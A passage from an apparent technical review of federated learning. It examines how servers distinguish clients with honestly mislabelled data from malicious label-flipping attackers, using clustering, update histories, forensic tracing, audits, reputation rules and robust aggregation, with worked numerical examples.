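The clustering usually placed mistaken clients with error rates of about 10–20% among the careful clients. It put those with higher error rates in clusters of their own and those with very high rates among the attackers. Augello and colleagues argue that even very noisy clients can still be told apart from malicious ones in the table of distances, but the clustering did not always separate them.

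This is what one would expect from the way labels enter the gradient. For a given model and set of apps, the gradient is a linear function of the labels. If $g_{\text{careful}}$ is the average gradient with correct labels and $g_{\text{flipped}}$ the average with every label reversed, a client that errs at random at rate $\varepsilon$ has an expected gradient of

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,g_{\text{careful}}+\varepsilon\,g_{\text{flipped}} .$$

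The mistaken client is a fifth of the way from the careful clients to the attackers at $\varepsilon=0.2$, and four-fifths of the way at $\varepsilon=0.8$. Real updates add up many training steps, during which the client's model changes, so they don't lie exactly on this line. But a client's position between the careful clients and the attackers still mainly indicates how many of its labels are wrong. At $\varepsilon=1$, the mistaken client and the attacker make identical errors, so no test on the updates can separate them.

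The highest simulated error rates are also rather odd, because an honest user who is wrong 90% of the time in a two-class task has probably reversed the label codes. Fed-RoSeC would likely group that user with the attackers.

The server can also put attackers in the wrong group. Augello and colleagues suggest that an attacker may want to hide its own malware, but their simulated attackers mislabel every app they have, which an attacker with that motive has little reason to do. If its own malware made up 5% of its apps and it labelled the rest correctly, its error rate would be 5%, and the server would probably classify it as careful.

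A more informative test would give malicious and mistaken clients the same error rate but different patterns of error. If the server could still tell them apart, it would be using something other than the number of wrong labels.

### Which end is honest

The kurtosis rule has a further difficulty in tasks with two classes, because careful clients and attackers who flip every label label apps in exactly opposite ways. Suppose a federation has 20 careful clients, 70 attackers and 10 mistaken clients that mislabel 60% of their apps. Swapping "malware" and "benign" in everyone's labels turns the 70 attackers into careful clients and the 20 careful clients into attackers, and lowers the mistaken clients' error rate to 40%.

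Swapping the class names only swaps the roles of the two classes in the model's last layer, so the distances between clients don't change. The pattern of distances is therefore the same in both federations, apart from chance differences. Any rule that uses only these distances will choose the same group as honest in both, and must be wrong in one.

The argument assumes that the attackers' apps are distributed like everyone else's. If many Sybils share one dataset, their updates will be more alike than those of honest users, and the server can use that difference to tell them apart. Augello and colleagues do not report how they divided the apps among the Sybils. Their good results with both few and many attackers suggest that something made the attackers' updates more uniform.

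The kurtosis rule was useful in these simulations. It placed the careful clients at the high end of the scale in about 71% of the experiments. When Augello and colleagues changed the method to always place them there, performance dropped sharply, especially at high noise.

But if the server identifies attackers by how similar their updates are, it is detecting coordination or a shared source of error, such as the same faulty virus scanner, rather than malice. An attacker could also make the Sybils' updates more varied by giving each one different apps.

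If the server chose wrongly, it would retrain the model on the attackers' data alone, and the careful clients would then change their correct labels to match the model's predictions.

### The same treatment for every suspect

Fed-RoSeC distinguishes mistaken clients from malicious ones in its model of the federation but does not use the distinction afterwards. All clients outside the careful group receive a model trained on the careful group's data and use it to correct their own labels. In the last stage, every client joins ordinary federated averaging again.

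A malicious client, unlike a mistaken one, has no good reason to cooperate. In the federation with $\eta=0.55$, the share of wrong labels fell below 10%, even though the attackers held 40% of all labels and had flipped every one. This was possible only because the simulated attackers corrected most of their labels. In another federation, 70% of the clients were malicious. If they had kept their false labels, at least 70% of the labels in the final stage would have been wrong, however well the server had sorted the clients.

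The server cannot check whether a client has corrected its labels. Each client also estimates how many of its own errors remain, and this estimate determines whether it can rejoin training early. The experiments therefore show that Fed-RoSeC can repair bad data when every client follows the procedure, but they provide much less evidence about how it would perform against an attacker that refuses to.

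### Intentions in FLToM

*FLToM* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes its method in terms of intention. The name refers to theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and intentions to others. In FLToM, a "belief" is a summary, about four kilobytes long, of how a client's model behaves. A neural network infers a client's intention by comparing the client's current belief with its earlier ones, with those of other clients and with how its model behaves on a small set of unlabelled examples at the server.

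Xiao and colleagues trained this network on 80,000 simulated cases from CIFAR-10 and a set of aerial photographs. In the simulations, malicious clients tampered with their model's parameters, falsified the belief they reported, did both, or trained on falsified labels. On a mixed set of validation cases, FLToM identified the type of client correctly 94% of the time, and it separated malicious from benign clients with 96% accuracy. On a different set of aerial photographs, the figures were 89% and 90%.

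FLToM's classes distinguish types of attack but do not include honest error. One simulated attack shifts every label to the next class, and another replaces all labels at random. FLToM would therefore have to classify an honest client with shifted codes or guessed labels as either an attacker or normal. The 94% figure measures how well it recognises types of attack when every wrong label is malicious.

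FLToM also did not always protect the model's accuracy well, even when its detection figures were good. On IID CIFAR-10 data, the label shift reduced the accuracy of a federation using FLToM from 70% to 53%, while federated averaging reached 51% under the same attack. FLToM did slightly better than the alternatives when some malicious and honest clients swapped roles during training. With shifted labels, it reached 56%, and the next best method, FLTrust, reached 54%.

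### Few experiments include both groups

Few experiments put mistaken and malicious clients in the same federation, even in papers that mention both. *Tackling Noisy Clients in Federated Learning with End-to-end Label Correction* (2024), which introduced FedELC, notes that malicious clients may deliberately supply badly labelled data. However, FedELC's server looks for noisy clients without distinguishing why they are noisy, and it applies label correction to all of them.

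*Federated Learning with Energy-Based Structured Probabilistic Inference* comes close to addressing the question that Chen and colleagues raised, although its experiments test corrupted data and attacks separately. It points out that the same disagreement between clients can have different causes and call for different responses. Its server assigns each client one of three labels, for full weight, a quarter of the usual weight, or exclusion. These labels are points on a single scale of reliability and don't correspond to careful, mistaken and malicious clients. A mistaken client can be excluded if its updates do a lot of harm, and a cautious attacker can keep its full weight.

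Gupta and colleagues mixed malicious clients with honest "unreliable" ones, whose pictures were blurred rather than mislabelled. The server still had trouble separating these clients from attackers who added random noise to their updates, because both ended up in the same outlying cluster. They assume that deliberate noise moves an update further from the rest than poor data does. The server sorts the cluster's members by their distance from the median of the other clients and sets a cutoff at the midpoint of the largest gap. With distances of 2.0, 2.2, 2.3, 5.1 and 5.5, the cutoff is 3.7, so the clients at 5.1 and 5.5 count as attackers.

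An attacker that added less noise could fall below the line and keep half its weight. Even with no attackers present, a cluster of several unreliable clients has a largest gap, and the server would wrongly treat the clients beyond it as malicious. All twelve experimental set-ups included at least one attacker of this type, so none tested that case.

A server may be able to tell noisy pictures from wrong labels because they affect the model differently, regardless of the client's intent. *Different Corruptions, Different Signals* (2026) compared noisy pictures with flipped labels in federations of ten clients. When eight clients had flipped 60% of their labels, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 69.7% to 31.1%. Noise in the pictures raised accuracy by 0.2 to 1.4 percentage points across the experiments.

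The study also measured the model's uncertainty about individual examples. Uncertainty helped to identify noisy pictures, but it was no better than guessing for flipped labels. A server that relied on it would therefore miss the harmful clients with flipped labels while detecting the harmless ones with noisy pictures.

Combining uncertainty with a test of the labels on the server might show whether the problem is in a client's pictures or its labels, but not why the labels are wrong.

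## Evidence from behaviour over time and from checks

Working with the same hospitals for months gives a server's operators evidence about why a client's labels are wrong that they could not get from a single update. They can check whether a client's behaviour changes over time and whether several clients change together. They can also test a client on examples with known answers, or train the client's staff and see whether their labels improve.

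### Consistency from round to round

An early method that used a client's history was *FLDetector* (2022). The server predicts each client's next update from its last one:

$$\hat g_i^{\,t}=g_i^{\,t-1}+\hat H^t\,(w_t-w_{t-1}).$$

Here $g_i^{\,t-1}$ is client $i$'s previous update, $w_t$ is the current shared model, and $\hat H^t$ is an estimate of how updates change as the model changes. Suppose a client last raised a parameter by 0.30, that parameter has since risen by 0.10 in the shared model, and $\hat H^t$ is −0.5. The server then predicts an update of 0.25. An update of 0.24 would fit the client's past behaviour, but −0.20 would not. The server flags clients whose updates stay far from the predictions over several rounds.

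A client that trains as instructed on a fixed dataset should send fairly predictable updates, whether its labels are wrong by mistake or were falsified before training began. For this reason, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024) write in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* that FLDetector "fundamentally cannot detect data poisoning attacks", meaning attacks through the training data alone. It can only catch clients that tamper with the update itself.

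A test of FLDetector used 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, on non-IID data. In one attack, the malicious clients added unusual pictures with false labels to their training data and otherwise followed the training program. On CIFAR-10, FLDetector missed all 20 attackers and flagged 64 of the 80 honest clients. The false alarms probably arose because the server uses the same Hessian estimate, $\hat H^t$, for every client, which fits badly when clients' data differ.

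A sudden inconsistency can also have an innocent cause. A hospital may hire a new annotator, replace a scanner or revise its code book, and its next updates will not match the predictions. A client that corrects honest labelling errors will look inconsistent too. If the hospital can show when its new code book took effect, that is better evidence of the cause than the updates themselves.

### Trends in the reported loss

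Bhaskar, Minimol and Binu (2026), in *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection*, propose a cheaper check that ignores the updates. Each client reports its average training loss $\ell_i^{(t)}$, and the server computes the relative change since the previous round:

$$\Delta_i^{(t)}=\frac{\bigl|\ell_i^{(t)}-\ell_i^{(t-1)}\bigr|}{\ell_i^{(t-1)}+\epsilon},$$

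where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The server flags a client if the change exceeds an upper threshold, which may indicate an attack. It also flags a client whose loss barely changes while still high, which may indicate a free rider. A flagged client has less weight for a fixed number of rounds and then recovers its full weight if nothing else happens.

Suppose the thresholds are 50% and 1%, and a loss above 0.3 counts as high. A mistaken hospital trains properly, but its labels contradict the shared model, so its loss only falls from 0.900 to 0.895. The server flags it for stagnation. The hospital then discovers that it has swapped two codes and corrects them, and its loss drops to 0.30. The server flags this 66% change too, because the formula treats a sudden improvement like a sudden deterioration.

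The experiment used handwritten digits, five clients with non-IID data and 20 rounds. The one malicious client manipulated the loss it reported rather than its labels. The shared model reached an accuracy of 0.84 with the defence and 0.41 with federated averaging. Federated averaging does not use the reported losses, so a false report alone could not have harmed the model, and Bhaskar and colleagues do not explain what else lowered the accuracy. They also report no rate of false alarms, and none of their honest clients had wrong labels, so the result is little evidence of how the defence treats mistaken clients.

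### Changes that several clients share

Clients under one attacker's control may well change their labelling at the same time, while mistaken clients that work separately should start and stop making an error at different times. Suppose each of five honest hospitals independently has a 1% chance of changing its labelling practice in any given round. If one changes, the chance that the other four change in the same round is $0.01^4$, or one in 100 million.

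However, if all five hospitals use the same labelling software, one faulty release would almost certainly produce the same timing. The timing is strong evidence of a common cause, but the server's operator still has to identify that cause, for instance by asking the hospitals which software they use.

Identical errors are weaker evidence of coordination, because people can arrive at the same wrong answer separately. Christoforou, Fernández Anta and colleagues (2018) model this in *Coping with Unreliable Workers in Internet-based Computing*, where workers decide individually whether to cheat, but all who cheat in a round return the same wrong result. The researchers assumed identical wrong results because they are the worst case for a majority vote.

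### Errors that serve someone's interest

An honest annotator's errors mostly depend on how difficult the examples are, while an attacker's depend on what it wants the model to do. A software company that labels other firms' apps accurately but marks its own malware as benign has an obvious self-interested motive, though it may sincerely believe that its apps are harmless. A hospital that calls doubtful scans malignant for fear of missing a cancer also serves its own interest in avoiding lawsuits, but it is not attacking the model. The server often doesn't know what a client stands to gain.

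Sometimes the harm only becomes visible after deployment, when the finished model makes a suspicious error. Jia and colleagues developed FLForensics to trace such an error back to the clients that caused it:

1. During training, the server stores the shared model and the clients' updates at regular checkpoints, by default every ten rounds.
2. When somebody reports that the model has wrongly assigned class $y$ to an input $x$, the server calculates how much each client contributed to that prediction.
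3. It repeats the calculation for a random input $x'$ and the same class $y$.
4. It clusters the clients by their two scores and flags those that contributed much to the error but comparatively little to the second prediction.

The score in step 2 is

$$s_i=-\sum_t \alpha_t\,\nabla\ell(x,y;w_t)\cdot g_i^{\,t},$$

where the sum runs over the checkpoints, $\alpha_t$ is the learning rate and $\ell(x,y;w_t)$ is the shared model's loss if $y$ is taken as the label of $x$. A positive score means that the client's updates made the wrong prediction more likely.

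Step 3 protects honest clients that hold many examples of class $y$. Their updates make the model more inclined to predict $y$ for any input, so these clients also get a high $s_i$. Suppose the attackers average 10 on the first score and 1 on the second, and an equally large group of honest specialists averages 8 and 12. The ratio of the second score to the first is 0.1 for the attackers, 1.5 for the specialists, and $13/18=0.72$ for both groups together. The server flags the attackers because their ratio is below 0.72.

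The combined ratio is a weighted average of the groups' ratios, so at least one group is always at or below it. Once any group has a positive score, the method will therefore flag someone as an attacker, even if no attack caused the model's error. Jia and colleagues suggest first checking whether the error looks planted. Their check was right for 48 of 50 planted errors and 49 of 50 ordinary ones.

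Across five datasets and three attacks, FLForensics classified at least 95% of clients correctly. In one test, eight of 40 clients labelled pictures of unripe bananas as cucumbers. The server found seven of the eight and wrongly flagged one of the 32 honest clients. An honest client that mistook unripe bananas for cucumbers would leave the same trace as the attackers. The accompanying proofs exclude such clients because they assume that honest clients never make the harmful prediction more likely.

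FLForensics also fails against attacks that lower overall accuracy, because no particular input stands out. It needs individual updates, so it does not work with ordinary secure aggregation. The CIFAR-10 experiment required 15 gigabytes of storage, and Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the stored updates create a privacy risk if someone breaks into the server after training.

### Test items with known answers

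Crowdsourcing requesters often mix items with known answers into ordinary work, and a federated server could likewise send each hospital scans whose correct labels it already knows. A hospital that mislabels by mistake should make roughly the same errors on these scans as on its own, while a malicious hospital with competent staff could label them all correctly.

The test measures how well the client's staff can label, which may differ from how well they labelled the training data. Suppose a hospital's staff label 38 of 40 test scans correctly, but other evidence suggests that 30% of the hospital's training labels are wrong. If the staff had the same 30% error rate on the test, they would get 38 or more right only about once in 10,000 attempts, so lack of skill is a poor explanation for the wrong training labels.

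The gap could still have an innocent explanation. The hospital may have given the test to its best radiologist while trainees labelled the training data, or the old labels may follow a code book that the hospital has since replaced. The server's operator could ask who labelled the data and when.

A poor score is also ambiguous, because the test scans may come from an unfamiliar machine or a new annotator may still be learning the task. As calculated earlier, a score far below chance makes guessing implausible, but it does not rule out other explanations.

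### Audits and reputation in volunteer computing

In volunteer computing, people lend their computers to projects such as SETI@home, which analysed radio signals for signs of extraterrestrial life. Christoforou and colleagues study how such a project can get correct results from workers it doesn't trust. The project sends the same task to several workers. In some rounds it audits them by doing the task itself to see who was right. In the other rounds it accepts the answer whose supporters have the highest total reputation.

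The model has three types of worker. Altruistic workers are always right, malicious ones are always wrong, and rational ones cheat if it benefits them. With typical settings from the simulations, a reward for an honest answer lowers a rational worker's probability of cheating by 8 percentage points. Getting away with a false answer raises it by 9 points. If an audit exposes the cheating, the probability falls by 1 point without a fine and by 11 points with a fine as large as the reward.

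The paper compares four rules for calculating reputation, two of them adapted from BOINC, the software that many of these projects use. In the table below, $a$ is the number of audits, $v$ the number the worker passed and $k$ the number passed since the last failure. The last two columns show the results for a worker that fails 10 audits and then passes 30, and for one with the same results in the opposite order.

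| Rule | Reputation | 10 failures, then 30 passes | 30 passes, then 10 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | $(v+1)/(a+2)$ | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exponential | $0.5^{\,a-v}$ | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Newer BOINC rule | $0$ if $k<10$, otherwise $1-1/k$ | 0.97 | 0 |
| Older BOINC rule | $0$ if the error rate $\beta>0.05$, otherwise $1-\sqrt{\beta/0.05}$ | 0 | 0 |

Under the older BOINC rule, $\beta$ starts at 0.1, falls by 5% after each pass and rises by 0.1 after each failure.

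Christoforou and colleagues favour the exponential rule. They prove that it eventually leads to correct results with few audits if the pay is high enough and at least one worker is not malicious. In simulations with nine workers, it was the only rule that succeeded when the project paid just one worker enough to make honest work worthwhile. But when five of the nine workers turned malicious in round 500, as a software fault might cause, the linear rule adapted fastest.

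The exponential rule would be harsh on a mistaken client, because a reputation can never rise. A hospital that failed ten audits and then corrected all its labels would keep a reputation of 0.001 forever. The newer BOINC rule would largely restore its reputation, but it would do the same for an attacker that passed 30 audits in a row.

Rewards and fines might help to identify free riders, who could label better if they tried. These incentives are less useful for separating mistaken clients from malicious ones. A hospital that lacks the skill to label correctly will keep submitting wrong labels whatever the reward, and so will an attacker who cares more about damaging the model than about the payment. The volunteer-computing model does not separate mistaken clients from malicious ones either, since it counts a broken computer as malicious.

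A federated server can use any of these reputation rules, because they need only a record of passes and failures. Audits are harder to apply because the server cannot relabel a hospital's private scans. It has to rely on test items or send an independent expert to check a sample on the hospital's premises. Majority voting is impossible when every client labels different scans, and some scans have no single correct label.

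### Whether instruction helps

If a hospital has misunderstood the labelling rules, a clear explanation should reduce the errors that the explanation covers. An attacker has no reason to change its labels unless it wants to appear honest. But a lack of improvement is weak evidence of malice, because instruction often has little effect on honest people.

*Toward a Learning Science for Complex Crowdsourcing Tasks* (Doroudi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) compared several kinds of training for difficult web searches. Each group started with 362 to 397 workers.

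| Training before the test | Correct answers | Workers who completed at least one test task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 53% |
| Two extra tasks, no feedback | 54% | 25% |
| Two extra tasks, each followed by an expert's solution | 51% | 26% |
| Two expert solutions to read | 61% | 52% |
| Two other workers' solutions to check | 55% | 44% |

Known-answer tasks with feedback, probably the most obvious training for a server to offer, raised accuracy by only three percentage points. Even that may overstate the effect, because half as many workers stayed for the test as in the untrained group, and those who stayed may have been more capable. Reading expert solutions raised accuracy by 13 points without causing more workers to leave. These were search tasks, so the effects on labelling could differ.

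*Training Workers for Improving Performance in Crowdsourcing Microtasks* (Gadiraju, Fetahu and Kawase, 2015) also found modest gains from training workers on four kinds of short task. Among 1,200 workers, training improved performance by up to 5% and cut the time they needed by up to 41%. The paper also reports that training eliminated malicious workers, which could mean that it drove them away rather than changing their behaviour.

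*Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis* (2022) analysed 14,040 images labelled by 156 professional annotators and 708 Mechanical Turk workers. Adding example pictures to the instructions improved the annotations significantly, but adding more text did not. If a hospital is mislabelling images by mistake and its labels don't improve after the server sends it a longer manual, the reason may be that the manual doesn't help.

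Advice during labelling can also help. *LabelAId* (2024) tested a system that showed some participants pop-up advice while they labelled. Across the 3,574 labels that they and a control group produced, the participants who were shown advice were more precise for every type of label and took about as long. However, participants who more often opened the screens with examples and common mistakes were not more accurate, so it is unclear which part of the system helped.

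The server could adapt the training in *Fast Object Class Labelling via Speech* (2018) to test fairly whether a client can improve. Annotators label 80 practice images and see their mistakes after each one. If they miss the accuracy target, they can repeat the training as often as they like. Researchers seldom describe such training, and it may be unusual. *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* (2021) examined 45 machine-learning papers with original human labels, and only seven gave any details of training with feedback.

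The server also needs enough test items to detect an improvement. If a client's true accuracy rises from 48% to 61% between two 40-item tests, the standard error of the difference is 11 percentage points, almost as large as the 13-point improvement. Reducing the standard error to half the improvement takes about 115 items per test. Better scores show only that the staff have learned something, and the hospital's old labels stay wrong until somebody corrects them.

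### Signs that attackers can imitate

An attacker that knows which behaviour the server treats leniently can imitate it. Suppose 90 clients are mistaken and 10 are malicious, and the server is lenient with those that improve after instruction. If 54 mistaken clients and one malicious client improve, fewer than 2% of the improvers are malicious. If all ten malicious clients learn of this policy and improve too, they make up 10 of the 64 improvers, or 16%. Improvement would then be slight evidence of malice, since only 10% of all the clients are malicious, but most of the improvers would still be honest.

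Imitating honest clients can make an attack less effective. FLDetector's developers argue that this is true of attacks that evade their method, and Jia and colleagues found something similar for FLForensics. Their standard attack on CIFAR-10 succeeded on 68% of the targeted inputs, and the server identified every attacker. In a weaker version, 35% of the attackers escaped detection, but the attack succeeded on only 20% of the inputs. A 20% success rate may still be unacceptable if the inputs are tumour scans.

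## Excluding a client or reducing its weight

The server has to combine the clients' updates in every round, even when nobody knows why a client's labels are wrong. It can still exclude a suspect client or reduce its weight. This helps if the client's updates do more harm than good, but it also discards or discounts whatever the client got right, and it often affects honest clients with unusual data.

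### Four robust aggregation rules

A server can limit the effect of bad updates without identifying the bad clients. It replaces the weighted average with a robust aggregation rule, which reduces the influence of updates that lie far from the others. Four such rules are standard. Let $n$ be the number of clients, $\Delta_i$ the update from client $i$, and $f$ the number of bad clients the server wants to withstand.

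- *Coordinate-wise median*: for each parameter separately, the server takes the middle value.
- *Trimmed mean*: for each parameter, the server drops the $f$ largest and $f$ smallest values and averages the rest.
- *Geometric median*: the server finds the point $z$ with the smallest total distance to all the updates, $\sum_i\lVert z-\Delta_i\rVert$.
- *Krum*: the server uses the whole update of one client, the one closest to its neighbours.

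Krum comes from *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017). Each update gets a score,

$$s_i=\sum_{j\in N_i}\lVert\Delta_i-\Delta_j\rVert^2,$$

where $N_i$ contains the $n-f-2$ updates nearest to $\Delta_i$, and the lowest score wins. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) gives the condition $n\ge 2f+3$, so a federation needs at least five clients to withstand one bad one.

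Suppose five hospitals return changes of 0.10, 0.12, 0.13, 0.17 and −0.92 for a single parameter. The mean is −0.08, so the fifth hospital alone reverses the direction of the change. The median is 0.12, and so is the geometric median, because there is only one parameter. With $f=1$, the trimmed mean averages 0.10, 0.12 and 0.13 to get 0.117. Krum compares each value with its two nearest neighbours and chooses 0.12, whose score is $0.01^2+0.02^2=0.0005$.

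All four rules give a result close to 0.13, the average of the other four hospitals, which is the right answer if the fifth hospital has flipped its labels. If the fifth is instead an honest hospital whose patients have a disease that the others never see, the right answer is −0.08, and all four rules miss it by about 0.2.

With many parameters, the coordinate-wise median can discard every client's contribution. Suppose three clients each hold a different class, and each raises a different parameter by 1. Their updates are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The median for every parameter is zero, so the model does not change. The mean and the geometric median would both raise each parameter by one third.

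### What averaging keeps

Jiang and colleagues tested these rules on clients that had wrong labels but included no attackers. They divided CIFAR-10 among 100 clients and trained ten in each round. In the main settings, the class mix was moderately skewed (a Dirichlet parameter of 1), and the share of symmetric noise rose steadily from zero at the first client to 40% or 80% at the last. Another setting used the human labelling errors in CIFAR-10N and gave each client only a few classes. The F1 scores below measure how well the shared model classified clean test images.

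| Rule | Noise 0–40% | Noise 0–80% | Human errors, few classes per client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 73.38 | 54.15 | 64.10 |
| Geometric median | 71.63 | 54.32 | 62.94 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 70.45 | 56.03 | 33.15 |
| Trimmed mean | 63.30 | 43.05 | 47.64 |
| Krum | 34.10 | 25.81 | 15.12 |

For the setting in the first column, Jiang and colleagues also report 70.37 for the median in a later table, a negligible difference. Their two scores for Krum in that setting, 34.10 and 25.89, differ much more, so Krum's exact score means little.

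Averaging did well at low noise because even the worst client's labels were useful. With ten classes and 40% symmetric noise, the correct label is still 56 percentage points more common than any particular wrong one, and the scattered errors largely cancel in the average. The gap shrinks to 44 points at 50% noise and 11 points at 80%, and disappears at 90%. This fits the second column, where the median overtook averaging, though only by two points.

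Krum lost so much because it discarded nine of the ten updates in each round. Clients held 500 pictures on average, so each round used the training on about 500 pictures and wasted the training on about 4,500. The chosen client also had its own mix of classes, and five passes over its data pulled the model towards that mix. With only a few classes per client, the new shared model had just been trained on pictures that lacked most of the classes it was supposed to recognise.

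The trimmed mean's low score is harder to explain. The trimmed mean discards more than the mean but less than the median, so one would expect its score to fall between theirs. Jiang and colleagues do not discuss this, and the low score may depend on details of their implementation.

Krum can also go wrong when every update is honest. *Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning* (2025) proves that Krum's error relative to the geometric median is "unbounded" even without an attacker. That error may still be small, because the paper divides it by the uncertainty that attackers create. Without attackers that uncertainty is zero, so even a tiny error gives an infinite ratio.

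### Removing the worst clients

An operator may prefer to remove bad clients permanently. An early method for this was ClipFL, which Morafah, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Learning Client Pruning for Noisy Labels*, tested on 100 clients, 50 of which had symmetric noise:

1. In each of the first 80 rounds, ten randomly chosen clients train the model, and the server tests their models on a clean validation set.
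2. The server averages the best five models and adds one to the "noise candidacy score" of each of the other five clients.
3. After round 80, it permanently removes the 50 clients with the highest scores.
4. The remaining clients train for another 40 rounds with ordinary averaging.

On IID CIFAR-10 data, pruning raised the accuracy of federated averaging from 55.6% to 69.4% when the noisy clients had 50% wrong labels, and from 42.2% to 59.1% when they had 80%. Morafah and colleagues combined pruning with four training algorithms in eight settings each. It lowered accuracy in three of the 32 combinations, by 1.0 to 2.7 percentage points. All three had the lower noise level, at which a larger share of the removed labels was correct.

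With IID data, 88–98% of the removed clients had noisy labels. With skewed data, the figure fell as low as 66%, meaning the server removed 17 of the 50 clean clients and kept 17 noisy ones. Average accuracy still rose in that case, from 46.9% to 53.0%, but this could hide serious losses on the classes best represented in the 17 clean clients' data.

The score is flawed because it counts bad results without dividing by the number of tests. A clean client that trains 12 times and misses the top five in 5 of them scores 5. A noisy client that trains four times and fails every time scores 4, so the server would remove the clean client first. The experiment also gave the server favourable conditions, since it removed exactly as many clients as were noisy and had 5,000 trusted pictures, while each client had about 450. With the same settings and only ten noisy clients, it would have removed at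 least 40 clean ones.

A more recent study, *Assessing the Impacts of Imperfect Datasets on Client Selections in Federated Learning* (Tsai, Yen and Chen, 2026), also recommends exclusion, but only for severe errors. It compared three kinds of mislabelling on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. In random mislabelling, each example has a fixed probability of getting a random label. In sequential mislabelling of degree 3, classes 1, 2 and 3 get the labels 2, 3 and 4. Cyclic mislabelling is the same except that the last class in the chain gets the label 1.

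Sequential mislabelling did the most damage, and at degree 7 the model failed to learn. A likely reason is that it gives two classes the same label, which destroys the information that separates them. At degree 3, no example is labelled 1 any more, and label 4 covers two classes. Cyclic mislabelling still gives every class its own label, though the wrong one. Tsai and colleagues mark the cyclic results as "with 90 clients" and normally used 100, so the comparison may not be exact.

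They then gave 80% of the clients sequential errors of degree 3 or 5. Excluding these clients clearly improved accuracy in two of the tests, and Tsai and colleagues conclude that mislabelled samples contributed nothing valuable. That conclusion is too strong as a general rule. In the *AntiFLipper* experiments, excluding attackers that had flipped a quarter of their labels lowered accuracy, because their other labels were correct.

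Excluding honest clients, by contrast, made the model less accurate. In this test, 90% of the clients had all ten classes, and the excluded clients had only two, four or seven. Training converged sooner without them, but their labels were all correct and their images evidently still helped the model.

In both tests, Tsai and colleagues knew which clients to leave out. A real server would have to identify them, and the study's quality score cannot do this reliably. The score is the accuracy of a client's model on the server's test set, rescaled so that the worst client gets 0 and the best gets 1. It falls both when labels are wrong and when a client has few classes, and Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot separate the two. When scores vary widely, their selection method still favours clients with high scores, so it may fail to select the honest clients whose exclusion had lowered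 accuracy.

### When the plain mean is hard to beat

Robust rules guard against attackers that can send any update. A client that can only change its labels is much weaker, because it still runs the prescribed training program on its own examples. *Mean Aggregator Is More Robust than Robust Aggregators Under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and Ling, 2024) proves that the plain mean is close to the best possible rule against such clients if honest clients' data differ enough. The paper's definition of an attack covers any client that follows the protocol but has some wrong labels, so the theorem applies to mistaken clients as well as malicious ones.

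Let $\delta$ be the share of clients with wrong labels, and let $g$ be the average gradient of the clients with correct labels. The proof assumes limits on two distances:

- $\xi$ is the largest distance between $g$ and the gradient of any client with correct labels. It measures how much honest data differ.
- $A$ is the largest distance between $g$ and the gradient of any client with wrong labels. It measures how much harm one such client can do.

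It also assumes that every client has the same number of examples, that the average loss has a lower bound, and that its gradient changes smoothly with the model.

If $b$ is the average gradient of the clients with wrong labels, the plain mean is $(1-\delta)g+\delta b$. Its distance from the right answer is

$$\lVert(1-\delta)g+\delta b-g\rVert=\delta\lVert b-g\rVert\le\delta A .$$

An attacker could make $A$ enormous by multiplying its update by 1,000, but not by changing a label, which shifts the gradients of two output biases by only 1 each. Peng, Li and Ling prove a limit on $A$ for softmax regression, which has only the output layer described earlier. $A$ also stayed bounded in experiments with neural networks.

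The theorem measures error by the squared length of $g$ at the final model, which is zero when no small step would lower the honest clients' average loss. Apart from a term that shrinks as training continues, this error is at most

$$10\,\delta^2A^2\ \text{ for the mean},\qquad 10\,\rho^2\xi^2\ \text{ for a robust rule}.$$

$\rho$ describes how closely a robust rule tracks the honest average, and it is at least the smaller of $\delta/(1-2\delta)$ and 1. When each honest client holds a single class that no other honest client has, $A$ is at most of the same order as $\xi$. The mean's error is then of order $\delta^2\xi^2$, and no rule that treats clients anonymously can guarantee a lower order, which is what "order-optimal" means. The corresponding bound for the trimmed mean is of order $\delta^2\xi^2/(1-2\delta)^2$. Ignoring constants, this is 25 times as large when 40% of the clients have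 wrong labels.

The proof that no anonymous rule can do better uses two federations that look identical to the server. Suppose six of ten clients send 0 and four send 1.

| | Right answer | Error of the mean (0.4) | Error of the median (0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four clients sending 1 have wrong labels | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Those four are honest, and four of the six sending 0 have wrong labels | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.67 |

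The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so it must give the same answer. The median has no error if the minority is wrong, but an error of 0.67 if the minority is honest. The mean has some error in both cases, but never more than 0.40. An answer of 0.33 would limit the error to 0.33 in both cases, and no answer has a smaller worst-case error.

In an extended version of the paper, Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) tested the rules on handwritten digits with ten clients, one of which changed some or all of its labels from $b$ to $9-b$. A smaller Dirichlet parameter makes the clients' data differ more.

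| Dirichlet parameter | Labels flipped at one client | Mean | Trimmed mean | LFighter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | None | 94.6% | 80.1% | 86.8% |
| 0.01 | 40% | 94.2% | 78.6% | 86.3% |
| 0.01 | All | 85.1% | 72.6% | 81.6% |
| 0.1 | 40% | 94.2% | 89.4% | 92.0% |
| 0.1 | All | 83.3% | 80.5% | 94.5% |
| 5 | All | 94.2% | 93.7% | 94.4% |

The first row is perhaps the most useful for an operator. Every label was correct, yet the trimmed mean reduced performance by more than 14 percentage points because it kept discarding honest clients' values.

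In the fifth row, the mean is the wrong choice. The client had flipped every label, and LFighter, which excludes the smaller and tighter of two clusters, did 11 points better than the mean. The theorem gives the mean no advantage when $A$ is much larger than $\xi$, as happens when honest clients resemble one another and one client's labels are badly wrong. The theorem also does not cover clients that tamper with their updates or exaggerate the size of their datasets.

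A targeted attack is also possible when the average error is small. If malignant tumours make up 1% of the scans, an attack that makes the model miss many of them may hardly change the average loss. The theorem bounds the average but gives no guarantee for a particular class or hospital.

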